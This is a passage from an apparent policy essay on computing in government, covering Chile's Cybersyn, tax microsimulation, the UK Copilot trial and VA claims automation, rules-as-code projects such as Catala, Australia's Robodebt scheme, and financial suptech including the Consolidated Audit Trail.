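The main test came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Government staff used the telex network to learn where fuel and materials were running short, which roads were open and which trucks they could still send. This helped them keep supplies moving. The strike ended in November, after Allende had brought military officers into his cabinet, so the network was only partly responsible for the outcome.

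The historian Eden Medina, whose *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) is the standard history, gives the telex network substantial credit for its role in the strike but is more reserved about the rest of the project. The daily reports often came late, the simulator never became a guide to policy, and the government never ran the economy from the operations room. Workers took very little part in decisions, though Beer had hoped they would. Factory reports could not stop inflation or restore the foreign credit that Chile had lost. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could see how a finished version would perform.

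The most useful part of Chile's system was the simplest, which let people send messages quickly and left the decisions to them. The Soviet Union had a much larger plan but achieved less. In the 1960s the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed OGAS, a national network of computer centres for planning the economy. Soviet leaders considered it in 1970, but the finance minister opposed it and they approved only a reduced version. Ministries then built separate systems that mostly could not exchange data. They had good reason to, since sharing their figures would have meant losing some control over their own factories.

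### Calculating a reform household by household

A less dramatic use of computers, microsimulation, has lasted to this day. Economists usually modeled an economy using totals, such as national income. In 1957 the economist Guy Orcutt proposed representing individual people, households and firms, applying rules to each one, and adding up the results. Gorham, who had written about PPBS as an insider, became the first president of the Urban Institute in Washington in 1968, and Orcutt later built a model of American households there.

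An invented example shows why individual households matter. Seven million households pay 20 per cent tax on income above 10,000, and the government wants to raise the threshold to 12,000.

| Income | Households | Tax now | Tax after reform | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11,000 | 2 million | 200 | 0 | 400 million |
| 30,000 | 3 million | 4,000 | 3,600 | 1,200 million |
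| 90,000 | 1 million | 16,000 | 15,600 | 400 million |

The reform costs 2 billion a year. An estimate based only on the average income of 30,000 would give every household 400, for a total of 2.8 billion, and would not show that the poorest million gain nothing. A real model calculates the effect on each of many thousands of households drawn from tax records or surveys, and weights each by the number of similar households in the population. It also covers benefits, which may fall as income after tax rises.

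Budget officials call such an estimate a score. In the US, the Joint Committee on Taxation scores tax bills for Congress and the Congressional Budget Office scores most others, both with the help of microsimulation. The UK Treasury and the independent Institute for Fiscal Studies have their own models, and EUROMOD covers the European Union countries. Once a model exists, staff can change one threshold and very quickly score another version of a reform.

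Microsimulation estimates how much money a rule would move and to whom. This is a narrower task than that of PPBS, which required every department to connect all its spending with its purposes. New York's analysts also had a narrow task, but they measured minutes when the city cared about lives and homes. Tax models estimate the money itself, which is what legislators want to know about. Staff can check a model by simulating last year's rules and comparing the result with what the tax office collected. Gaps remain, partly because people under-report benefits in surveys, but staff can see them and adjust.

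A model also needs an institution responsible for it. Green and Kolesar write that the RAND institute in New York had no constituency outside the mayor's office, and it closed in 1975, although the fire department had by then set up its own analysis division. Cybersyn ended with Allende's government. The Congressional Budget Office keeps its staff and data when power changes hands, and it gives both parties the same cost estimates. There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions matters most. Luck and timing also played a part, since Chile's system had less than two years.

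The method is weakest when people change their behaviour. Suppose that, after the reform, each household with an income of 30,000 decides to earn 500 more. These three million households would then pay an extra 300 million in tax, and the cost would fall from 2 billion to 1.7 billion. The figure of 500 has to be estimated from studies of how people responded to earlier tax changes, and economists dispute such estimates. Some researchers now hope that language models could simulate these reactions.

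## AI assistants for officials, 2023 to 2026

The third premise is that AI can supply the cognitive labour that governments lack. Many officials now have a language model on their office computers. An AI assistant finds information, gives advice or writes a draft, and an official then decides. Much of the evidence on whether this speeds up government comes from a large British trial and from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which pays disability benefits to veterans.

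### Counting the uses

US federal agencies have to publish an inventory of how they use AI. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), 56 agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025, up 105 per cent from 1,757 in 2024. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives the 2024 total as 2,133, which makes the rise 69 per cent. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 of the 2025 uses, about half, had reached a pilot or regular operation. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the news site FedScoop that the growth probably came from better reporting, new uses and NASA, whose list had grown especially fast.

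The inventory is a poor guide to assistants in particular. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies certify once a year that they have uses of common commercial software instead of listing each one, unless a use is "high-impact". An agency might therefore give all its staff a commercial chatbot for routine tasks without adding an entry.

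Agencies labeled 445 uses high-impact, which requires them to test the system, have it independently reviewed, monitor it and let people appeal its results. For each safeguard, about seven in ten agencies provided no information, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register of what they reported. The register is based on the agencies' own descriptions, not on audits of the systems, so some of the unreported safeguards may exist.

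### Twenty-six minutes a day

The British government wants to save £45 billion a year by raising public sector productivity, and AI is central to the plan (Horton, *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025). Copilot puts a language model into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. From the end of September to the end of December 2024, the Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 staff at 12 organisations, including the tax authority and the Home Office. Earlier pilots there had used at most 300 licences. The service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

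The figure comes from a survey that 7,115 people answered near the end of the trial. They chose a range for the time they saved each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The researchers took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. More than a third of respondents reported saving over half an hour, while 17 per cent noticed no clear saving. Copilot saved the most time on drafting documents, and 82 per cent said they would not want to go back to working without it.

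The researchers describe no comparison group of staff who did similar work without the tool, so the result depends on how well people can judge the time a task would otherwise have taken. Those who answered the survey were probably also keener than those who didn't. Only 2 per cent of them had never used Copilot, but Microsoft's usage records show that about a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If the inactive fifth saved nothing and the survey is right about everybody else, the average across all licences would be about 21 minutes. The researchers caution that self-reported savings should be read alongside other research on what such savings are worth. The government told MPs that the methodology was "robust" (UK Parliament, *AI in Government*, 2025).

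More than 95,000 people use VA GPT, the US Department of Veterans Affairs' internal chatbot, and they report saving two to three hours a week, according to the trade magazine FedTech. That is 24 to 36 minutes a day, close to the British figure. The similarity makes it more likely that staff do notice a benefit, but both figures are users' own estimates and could reflect the same optimism.

Even if the British estimate is right, the saving is hard to turn into faster decisions. Saving 26 minutes a day for each of 20,000 people equals the working time of about 1,170 full-time staff, but departments can't assign that time to a backlog because it comes in small pieces, such as nine minutes from scheduling a meeting, spread across people with different jobs. The trial did not count the letters, cases or policies that departments finished, so it can't show whether any member of the public waited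 less. The saving is also only about 6 per cent of a working day. In the earlier example of a 36-month rule, cutting 6 per cent from the 20 months of analysis and drafting would save about five weeks.

Policy staff, whose work matters most for new problems, found Copilot good at extracting themes from documents but weak when the sources contained conflicting opinions or needed a lot of context. The trial used language models from 2024, and current ones are much more capable, so this complaint may no longer hold.

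### Faster claims at Veterans Affairs

VA offers a better test because it counts finished decisions. Veterans apply to VA to be compensated for injuries and illnesses that began or got worse during their service. In fiscal 2025 it paid more than $195 billion to 6.9 million veterans and relatives, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by the chief scientist of GAO, the congressional auditor.

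In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, VA introduced a tool called Automated Decision Support (ADS). It collects a veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords and measurements, and writes a summary for the employee who will decide the claim. If the records contain too little evidence, it orders a medical examination. Veterans who served in certain places are entitled to compensation for some conditions without proof that military service caused them. ADS can check, for example, whether a sailor was within 12 nautical miles of one of those places. ADS therefore finds information, the lowest of the four degrees of delegation. It does not decide claims, as Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, told Congress in April 2026.

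Devlin also reported that the average time to process a claim had fallen by 42 per cent since January 2025, from 141 days to 81 (Government Executive, *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*, 2026). The table adds earlier figures from VA (2025) and from Gallucci, in the Veterans of Foreign Wars statement *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*. The latest figure is from Keller (2026), in *VA says it processed a record 3.11 million disability compensation claims*.

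| Date | Average days to process a claim |
|---|---|
| End of fiscal 2013 | 378 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 152 |
| 20 January 2025 | 141.5 |
| 21 June 2025 | 131.8 |
| April 2026 | 81 |
| October 2026 | 69.2 |

At the April hearing Devlin said accuracy was over 94 per cent. Representative Tim Kennedy replied that only 83.31 per cent of claims were accurate. Both figures can be right, because one claim usually covers several conditions, or "issues", such as a bad knee, hearing loss and poor sleep. If VA decides each issue correctly with probability a, and errors are independent, it gets all n issues in a claim right with probability aⁿ. With a = 0.94 and n = 3, this is 0.83, so the two figures are consistent if a typical claim has about three issues.

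Sandra Flint, another VA official, defended counting by issue because counting by claim marks a whole claim wrong for a single mistake and hides where the problem lies. Counting by issue does help managers find weak spots, but a veteran has to go back to VA if any of the three decisions is wrong, and about one claim in six contains an error.

Devlin called the accuracy rate the highest in two years. The rise is a partial recovery, since the rate was closer to 97 per cent in early 2022, according to The War Horse (2026), a newsroom that covers military life, and a VA spokesman said it had fallen to 90 per cent by the end of the Biden administration. VA has not met either the 98 per cent target reported by The War Horse or the 96 per cent target, for a different averaging period, reported in KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*.

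### How much of the speed came from AI

By April 2026, ADS was helping with about 50,000 decisions a month, according to an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, published by KSL. VA finished 3.11 million claims in fiscal 2026, or about 259,000 a month, so ADS was involved in roughly one in five. If those claims would otherwise have taken 141 days on average and ADS made them instant, the average for all claims would fall by about 27 days, less than half of VA's 60-day improvement.

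The true direct effect must be much smaller. Claims that go through ADS still wait for examinations and for an employee to decide them, and the tool was already handling about 25,000 a month in 2023. But this calculation leaves out the time ADS frees for other claims. Jason Anderson, who decided claims until May 2025, told The War Horse that ADS certainly let him process more claims, although it was "really hit or miss" and he often had to find what it had overlooked. VA also uses software to search claim files and AI to fill in memos about exposure to toxic substances, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs*.

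VA also hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and they gained experience as waiting times fell. In May 2025 it brought back mandatory overtime of up to 25 hours a month, which continued except for a break between October and December. The average wait fell by only 10 days in the five months to June 2025, but by another 51 in the next ten months. Overtime fits this timing well, though VA was also extending ADS to more conditions.

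A wave of claims was also coming to an end. The PACT Act of 2022 gave more veterans a right to compensation for exposure to burn pits and toxic chemicals, and by 2024 the backlog, meaning claims pending for more than 125 days, exceeded 400,000. Mark Takano argues in *Ranking Member Takano's Remarks at Hearing on VA Disability Claims Backlog* (House Veterans' Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) that VA had foreseen the fall in October 2022, when it projected a drop to about 100,000 by February 2025. The backlog reached that level about a year late, so the projection was less accurate than he suggests. Gallucci adds that VA received far more claims than it had projected. Still, the backlog was already shrinking when the current administration took office. Old claims count towards the average when staff finish them, so once most are gone the average falls even if nobody works any faster.

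The remaining delays limit how much software can help. Paul Shute, who used to direct VA's benefits automation, estimates that gathering and understanding the evidence and delivering the decision took up about 86 per cent of a claim's waiting time. Making the decision was one of the quickest steps. Gallucci says today's bottlenecks are almost entirely in evidence gathering and medical examinations. ADS can read a medical record as soon as it arrives, but much of the wait is for the armed forces to send the record, for a private doctor to answer or for an examination appointment.

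None of these accounts compares similar claims processed with and without ADS, so nobody can say exactly how many of the 60 days it saved. Automation probably helped noticeably, but hiring, overtime and the end of the surge in PACT Act claims together probably did more. VA's hiring plans support this view. *The VA plans to hire more than 2,000 more claims processors* (Keller, 2026) reports that in October 2026 VA announced it would hire more than 2,000 additional staff to process claims, an increase of about 15 per cent.

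### Errors that a summary can cause

VA's inspector general, its internal auditor, tested ADS in 2023 on claims for high blood pressure. The audit found deficiencies in 37 per cent of a first batch of 30 summaries and 57 per cent of a second batch of 30. Staff made wrong decisions on more than a quarter of the 60 claims, according to *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023), a news report on the audit. Having a person decide every claim did not prevent these errors. In the audit itself, *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), the inspector general reminded VA that employees must still search the evidence when they have a summary. VA has since improved the tool, and the inspector general approved its progress in December 2025.

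According to The Beam's investigation, VA recorded about 66,000 errors in collecting evidence for claims in fiscal 2021 and more than 329,000 in fiscal 2026. A VA spokesman pointed out that veterans were requesting four times as many reviews of denied claims as in 2020, so reviewers were bound to find more errors. This explains most of the fivefold rise, but reviewers also returned a larger share of the decisions they examined, 35 per cent, up from 23 per cent. VA's statistics do not separate human mistakes from automated ones. VA also hired thousands of employees and had to apply a complicated new law during those years, so the higher rate alone doesn't show that the software was at fault.

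The spokesman also denied that there was any evidence that ADS had caused errors. The 2023 audit contradicts him, at least for the version it examined. So does a 2025 ruling by the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the medical records of a veteran whose asthma claim VA had denied. These findings show that the tool can mislead, but not how often.

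Errors delay correct decisions because somebody has to fix them. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports that pending requests for a "higher-level review", in which a more senior employee looks at a claim again, have doubled since January 2025. If one claim in six contained an error and correcting it took another year, the average time to a correct decision would be about 142 days instead of 81. That would still be an improvement on early 2025, when claims contained more errors by VA's figures. But a department that published this average would have less reason to hurry the first decision.

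For some claims by the survivors of dead veterans, VA software grants the benefit and writes the letter without any human involvement, and passes the claims it can't grant to staff. The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 such decisions from September 2023 to August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural fault, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. At least 2 per cent of the decisions led to improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million. The software follows fixed rules, so a defect in one rule recurs in every decision that uses it.

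The inspector general also found that VA checked automated decisions less thoroughly than those made by staff, and that its plan for Congress did not fully explain that some claims were decided without a person. In 2026 a VA official told a House subcommittee that a trained employee decides "every disability claim". Survivor benefits are separate from disability benefits, so the statement can be true, but a listener would be unlikely to guess that software was deciding any claims alone.

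### Claims that nobody would have read

AI may help most where staff could never do the work themselves. The agency that runs Medicare receives four to five million payment claims a day and has about 500 fraud investigators. According to FedTech, the agency runs about 250 models daily to flag suspicious billing, and people then examine the riskiest cases. By its own account, the agency got a return of $14 for every dollar it spent on preventing fraud in fiscal 2024, but that figure does not isolate the contribution of AI.

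A missed item does less damage in fraud detection than at VA. If a model overlooks a false bill, the agency is roughly where it would have been without the model, since nobody could have read every bill. If ADS overlooks a medical record, the employee may trust the summary and miss something that he or she would once have found. Wrong accusations are the larger danger in fraud detection, though investigators can catch some of them before anybody loses money.

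### What gets in the way

VA reported 40 uses of AI in 2023, 229 in 2024 and 367 in 2025, according to Thomas, but GAO has repeatedly found that the department struggles with new technology of any kind. After three failed attempts over two decades to replace its health records system, VA started a fourth in 2017. GAO has made 43 recommendations on disability compensation since 2021, and 15 remain open.

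Thomas lists several obstacles to generative AI. VA officials told GAO that privacy rules can stop them from sharing information with other agencies, and that they had trouble getting the computing power and money they needed. Strict data security can prevent research altogether. Poor data make a model unreliable, and federal agencies are severely short of people with AI skills, partly because private firms pay better and hire faster. FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* reports that the inspector general has warned about using VA's chat tools in patient care, noting that they cannot search the web and so lack current knowledge.

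The government caused some of the shortage itself. The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in the summer of 2025, including one that translates old programs out of a 60-year-old programming language. According to FedTech, GAO found that staff reductions had removed 63 IRS employees who worked on AI. The IRS needed them to build and run the tools that might have made up for other departures.

By August 2026, the Social Security Administration, which decides on disability benefits for the general population, had lost nearly 8,000 more employees than it had hired. IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026) compares the agency's announcements with its data. First decisions took 185 days on average, 24 fewer than a year earlier, and the agency's chief called the year its best in 91 years. But the agency was not keeping up with its work. The number of people waiting for a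 first decision rose from 853,000 in a June update to 911,000 at the end of September, and the queue for appeal hearings grew over the year from about 281,000 to 358,000.

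## Law written as computer code

Some delay comes after a law is drafted, when each agency that has to apply it must interpret the text and have its programmers translate it into software. For *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) interviewed staff at a large French administration, where lawyers first turn a statute into a plain-language specification. Programmers then write code from the specification, often without looking at the statute, and spend hours on the phone asking the lawyers what it means.

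"Rules as code" is a proposal for governments to publish legal rules in a form that computers can execute, alongside the legal text, so that agencies, firms and citizens can all run the same version. Ordinary government software also applies the law, but it contains one agency's private interpretation, as in the VA program that grants survivors' benefits. A language model that reads a statute generates a new answer each time, so it may treat identical cases differently. A coded rule gives the same result whenever the facts are the same, and programmers can make it list the clauses behind each result.

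Merigoux and colleagues think the approach suits laws that amount to a calculation, such as those on taxes, family benefits, pensions and fixed penalties. Even in these laws, the calculation is often less definite than it looks.

### What counts as a month's income?

Suppose a city adopts this invented rule:

> A resident whose income in a month does not exceed 1,500 may claim a heating allowance of 80 for that month. A resident with a child under 18 may claim 120.

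A programmer might write:

```
income = all pay the resident RECEIVED in the calendar month

if income > 1500:             allowance = 0
else if has child under 18:   allowance = 120
else:                         allowance = 80
```

The first line has no counterpart in the legal text. The programmer had to add it because the program needs a rule for which payments belong to a month. For example, a childless resident who earns 50 a day and is paid every four weeks gets 1,400 each time. She has 13 paydays in an ordinary year, so two of them fall in the same month.

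| Meaning of "income in a month" | Her income | Allowance for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay received in the month | 2,800 in one month, 1,400 in the other eleven | 880 |
| Pay earned in the month | 1,550 in seven months, 1,500 or less in the other five | 400 |
| One twelfth of the year's pay | About 1,517 in every month | 0 |

All three readings are reasonable, and the city council probably never considered the choice. If the council codes the rule before voting, it can choose one reading and put it in the text. The rule also does not specify what happens in the month a child turns eighteen.

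British judges dealt with a similar problem in 2020. Universal Credit, the country's main welfare benefit, counts the pay people receive in each monthly period. When a payday fell on a weekend or holiday, some employers paid early, so their staff seemed to earn double in one period and nothing in the next. The Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted irrationally in not fixing this. Coding a rule can show that somebody has to choose how to interpret it, but not which interpretation is fair.

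### What governments have tried

French state researchers began OpenFisca, an open-source model of taxes and benefits, in 2011. It supports Mes Aides, a website launched in 2014 that helps people find out which of more than 600 benefits they can claim, according to Digital Government Hub's *Rules as Code Demo Day*. The government merged the site into a broader platform in 2020 after an internal dispute over authority, according to Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022). The National Assembly has also used OpenFisca to build LexImpact, a tool that lets legislators test changes to income tax.

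In 2018 New Zealand's Better Rules project brought policy staff, lawyers and programmers together for three weeks to rework existing laws, including one on paid holidays. They found it hard to code a law that had not been written with code in mind, and recommended writing the legal text and the code together. *Cracking the Code*, a 2020 report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also took up the idea. It argued that governments should issue an official machine-readable version of suitable rules, so that firms and agencies don't each have to make their own.

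Catala is a programming language designed for this purpose with the help of lawyers. Code in most programming languages handles special cases before the general rule, but statutes usually state the general rule first and add exceptions later, sometimes several paragraphs away. In US tax law, for example, people who sell their home can exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from their income. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and another removes the exclusion for anyone who used it for a different sale in the previous two years. In Catala, each paragraph of the law sits next to its own piece of code, and the compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, works out which exception applies.

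Merigoux and colleagues translated the 27 articles of the social security code that govern France's family benefits into a program of about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. Comparing it with OpenFisca, they found that OpenFisca applied an income cap to families with one child in the overseas territories, although the law exempts them. The error was corrected after they reported it. *Closing the Loop*, a 2026 paper on legal AI, places the error in the benefits fund's own production software, but Merigoux and colleagues found it in OpenFisca.

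Adoption has been slower than the technical work. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* lists two proofs of concept, one with the family-benefits fund and one with the tax administration. France calculated income tax with about 80,000 lines of code in a language that the tax administration had invented in 1990. Researchers wrote a new compiler for that code instead of coding the law again, and *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reports that the administration was moving its production system to that compiler.

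### Where coded law could save time

Legislators could test an amendment before they vote on it. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) expects coded statutes to show policymakers sooner how a tax amendment would affect revenue, which they could estimate by running the code in a microsimulation. A program can also search for unintended effects. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) uses a solver, a program that looks for combinations of facts that satisfy a logical formula, to list the cases where two coded versions of a rule give different answers. The paper suggests comparing a statute before and after an amendment. If the city raised its heating threshold to 1,600, the list should contain only residents with incomes between 1,500 and 1,600, and anyone else on it would point to a drafting mistake.

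Another aim is to find conflicts between rules. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Computing Research Association on the computing infrastructure that regulation needs, mentions a Utah law that the state's supreme court found "entirely inoperable" because its commands contradicted each other. In 2025 Virginia began using AI agents to search its regulations for contradictions and redundancies, but most of the regulatory cuts it reported came before then.

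Once rules are in code, ordinary software seems better than language models at finding faults in them. In a test described in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), automatic checks caught every structural fault that the researchers had planted. When sets of 64 rules contained one that could never apply, language models noticed it in only two or three sets out of ten.

If benefit offices, payroll firms and advice websites all ran the same shared code, a government could also update them all with one edit. Today each maintains its own version, and the French family-benefits fund's version has almost seven million lines of COBOL. Catala programs can be translated into languages such as Python and C, so an agency could insert them into an old system without replacing it. Chaudhri and colleagues note that few public collections of reusable rules exist yet.

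Coding law also takes time. Lawyers and programmers needed four two-hour sessions to code about 15 per cent of the section of the US tax code on home sales, a pace at which the whole section would take roughly 53 hours. Merigoux and colleagues think a small team could code the entire tax code in a few years, which is quick for such a large task but slow for a government that needs to act soon. Coded law also leaves waiting periods, reviews and votes unchanged.

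### Language models as coders

Language models could make the coding much cheaper, and they already write programs that run. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced Catala code that was 88.8 per cent syntactically valid in an experiment on French tax law. In *Time as Structure* (2026), 40 of 45 generated Catala programs ran. But a program that runs can still apply the law incorrectly. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), all the programs a Claude model wrote for a set of legal questions were valid, but 25.5 per cent of the answers were wrong.

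Vernie and Grabmair asked nine models to code ten provisions of EU law and compared the results in pairs. About half of the 304 comparable pairs disagreed on at least some cases. One provision concerned a ban on AI systems that infer a person's race from biometric data such as facial geometry. Four models exempted any such system used for law enforcement, and four exempted it only if the police had acquired the data lawfully. Legal commentators are also divided on this sentence, so the disagreement reflected a real ambiguity. In another case, on unfair contract terms, the disagreement came from one model's mistake. The models received only the provision, without the guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult. Comparing models also can't reveal an error that they all make.

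Researchers usually grade such programs against their own reading of the law. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, also compared them with 10,901 statements from Korean companies' annual reports, in which the companies say whether they count as small or medium-sized. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash received exactly the right provisions, its programs agreed with Bae's coded rule in 98.9 per cent of cases but with the companies' statements in only 89.0 per cent. Bae's rule agreed with the statements in 89.1 per cent. The model had therefore reproduced Bae's reading of the law almost perfectly, including where it differed from what the companies reported.

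Some of the remaining gap does not come from errors in the rule, since companies can misjudge their own status and Bae lacked data on who owned them. But a coder can also easily miss a provision. An appendix to a 2014 amendment let companies that were small under the old rules keep that status until March 2018. Without this appendix or the limit on how often a company could use a grace period, the coded rule agreed with the companies' statements in 83 to 86 per cent of cases from 2015 to 2017, compared with 89 to 90 per cent with both.

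The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious official plan for AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to build a map of federal and local laws and connect them with court rulings, government procedures and public services. AI would track the effects of laws and suggest amendments, and the government expects to make laws up to 70 per cent faster. The plan does not depend on publishing executable law. It would be hard to copy elsewhere because the country's Federal National Council only advises on legislation, which lets the government skip much of the bargaining that delays laws in a parliamentary democracy. Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that as AI agents take over writing and interpreting law, it could become more centralised, more brittle and easier for them to reshape.

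### Open words and hidden choices

Legislators often leave a term open on purpose, such as a "reasonable" notice period or a "suitable" job, because they can't foresee every case or could not agree on anything more exact. A German rule stops hospitals from offering certain operations if they perform too few of them, but insurers have to judge whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about a hospital's forecast. Bae found that over four years the share of hospital sites below the threshold that could still offer the operation rose from 34 to 64 per cent. A program that only compares numbers with a threshold could not have reproduced this result.

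A coded rule can ask an official to enter whether a job is suitable, and then calculate the payment. A person still makes the judgement, but the payment has to wait for it. A government that wants faster decisions might replace "suitable" with a maximum commuting distance, which would change the law to fit the software.

Coders also interpret the law without meaning to. For *Rules, Computation and Politics*, researchers rebuilt the program that calculates French housing benefits because the agency would not share its code. They also interviewed the officials who write the rules. They found small choices that programmers had made without anybody noticing, some by simplifying the law and some by treating it imprecisely. In an Australian experiment that Bae describes, legally trained people coded the same copyright law differently unless they first agreed on its key terms.

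Supporters can reply that agencies make these choices anyway, and that published code at least lets others find them. Chaudhri and colleagues would keep the legal text authoritative and treat the code as an aid, so a citizen could still argue that the code is wrong. This protection depends on people noticing the error. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law students some Catala code in which they had deliberately put a "greater than" sign where a "less than" sign belonged. After a short introduction and a question session, seven students certified that the code matched the law. Only two of the seven had spotted the mistake, so the other five had unknowingly approved a rule that did the opposite of what it should. The researchers found the results encouraging for beginners reading unfamiliar American law.

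### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office usually had only a total for the year or for a period of employment, so the scheme spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

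In a simplified example, the benefit is $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the claimant earns above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She earns nothing in those fortnights, so she correctly receives 13 × 550 = $7,150. The scheme averages her $26,000 income for the year to $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. It calculates that her benefit should have been 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $100 a fortnight, or $1,300 in total, and demands that she repay the $5,850 difference. The demand stands if she can't find her old payslips.

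Averaging income is accurate for people with steady earnings, but people who claim unemployment benefits have often just lost a job or work irregular hours. Officials had sometimes used averages before, but they usually checked with employers first. Automation removed most of that work and raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

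Advocates of rules as code can fairly object that Robodebt's software did not follow the law. A faithful program would have required the income for each fortnight and stopped when given only an annual total. Published code would also have let welfare lawyers see the averaging instead of inferring it from their clients' letters. But government lawyers warned in 2014 that the plan might not comply with the law, and the department went ahead. Ministers gave up averaging only in November 2019, when a claimant's case was before the Federal Court. Better code would not have made the government act on that warning, though it might have brought the court challenge sooner.

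Another reply is that central software makes mistakes easier to correct as well as to spread. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the affected debts from its records, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. By then some people had spent years repaying money they didn't owe. The department could have found the problem before it sent any letters by testing the rule against independent records, as Bae did in Korea. Fortnightly payslips from a few hundred claimants would have been enough to compare their real debts with the averaged ones.

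## Automated supervision of financial firms

Financial regulators use software to monitor banks, brokers and exchanges. These firms have lawyers and computers of their own, so they can challenge a regulator's findings more easily than the people Robodebt's software judged. Markets produce more records in a day than any staff could read, and a trader can break the law in less than a second. Finance is therefore the most developed example of regulators using automation to watch firms that move faster than officials can.

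Suptech, short for supervisory technology, is software that regulators use to oversee firms. The Monetary Authority of Singapore coined the word in 2017. *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen et al., 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, uses the term only for newer tools such as machine learning, not for supervisors' older systems. Regtech is software that firms use to comply with the rules. A bank's program for detecting money laundering among its customers is regtech, while an authority's program for ranking the reports from every bank is suptech. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, wrote in 2020 that suptech could give supervisors real-time signs of risk and that regtech could improve firms' compliance.

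The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a borderline case because it is a private organisation, funded by the US brokers it polices and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its market surveillance still counts as suptech because FINRA is checking other firms' conduct.

### From a trade to a court case

Suppose a drug company announces on Tuesday that a rival is buying it, and its shares jump. On the Friday before, somebody spent $60,000 on options that pay out if the shares rise. A regulator would trace the trade to that person in six steps.

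1. The law obliges the broker to report the order, with its time, price, quantity and an account code.
2. Software checks the report. It rejects a record with a missing time, or a trade that doesn't match what the exchange reported.
3. Another program looks for anomalies, and finds that this account has never bought options before and usually trades a twentieth of the amount.
4. The system ranks its alerts. This one moves up the list because the same account also bought shares just before two other takeovers.
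5. Investigators find out who owns the account, request phone records and learn that the owner's sister is a lawyer on the deal.
6. The regulator's lawyers try to prove in court that she told him.

Software can complete the first four steps within hours, but the last two often take years. The trading records show that the purchase was odd, but investigators still have to establish what the buyer knew. The SEC's Market Abuse Unit similarly searches old trades for people with improbable success across several companies. The agency has credited these searches with starting a number of insider-trading cases.

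### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full account of this "flash crash", partly because they had to piece together records from many separate trading systems. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of orders and trades in US stocks and options.

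The SEC approved the plan for the consolidated audit trail (CAT) in 2016, when the estimated cost was $55 million a year. By November 2024 the projection had passed $248 million, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Orders Operating Cost Cuts to CAT* (2025). Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* describes a decade of delays and puts the cost of building the system at more than $500 million. The trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group went to court over who should pay, and won. In July 2025 the judges struck down the funding plan but suspended their ruling to give the SEC time for an economic analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025).

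The SEC has since cut the CAT's costs by reducing what it does. Amendments from March 2026 shorten the time it keeps data and limit functions regulators seldom need (XBRL International, 2026). FTF News reports a 2026 budget of about $156 million, still almost three times the original estimate. The SEC has also stopped collecting customers' personal details, according to its chairman, Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*. This answers a serious privacy objection, but an analyst who finds a suspicious account now has to ask the broker who owns it.

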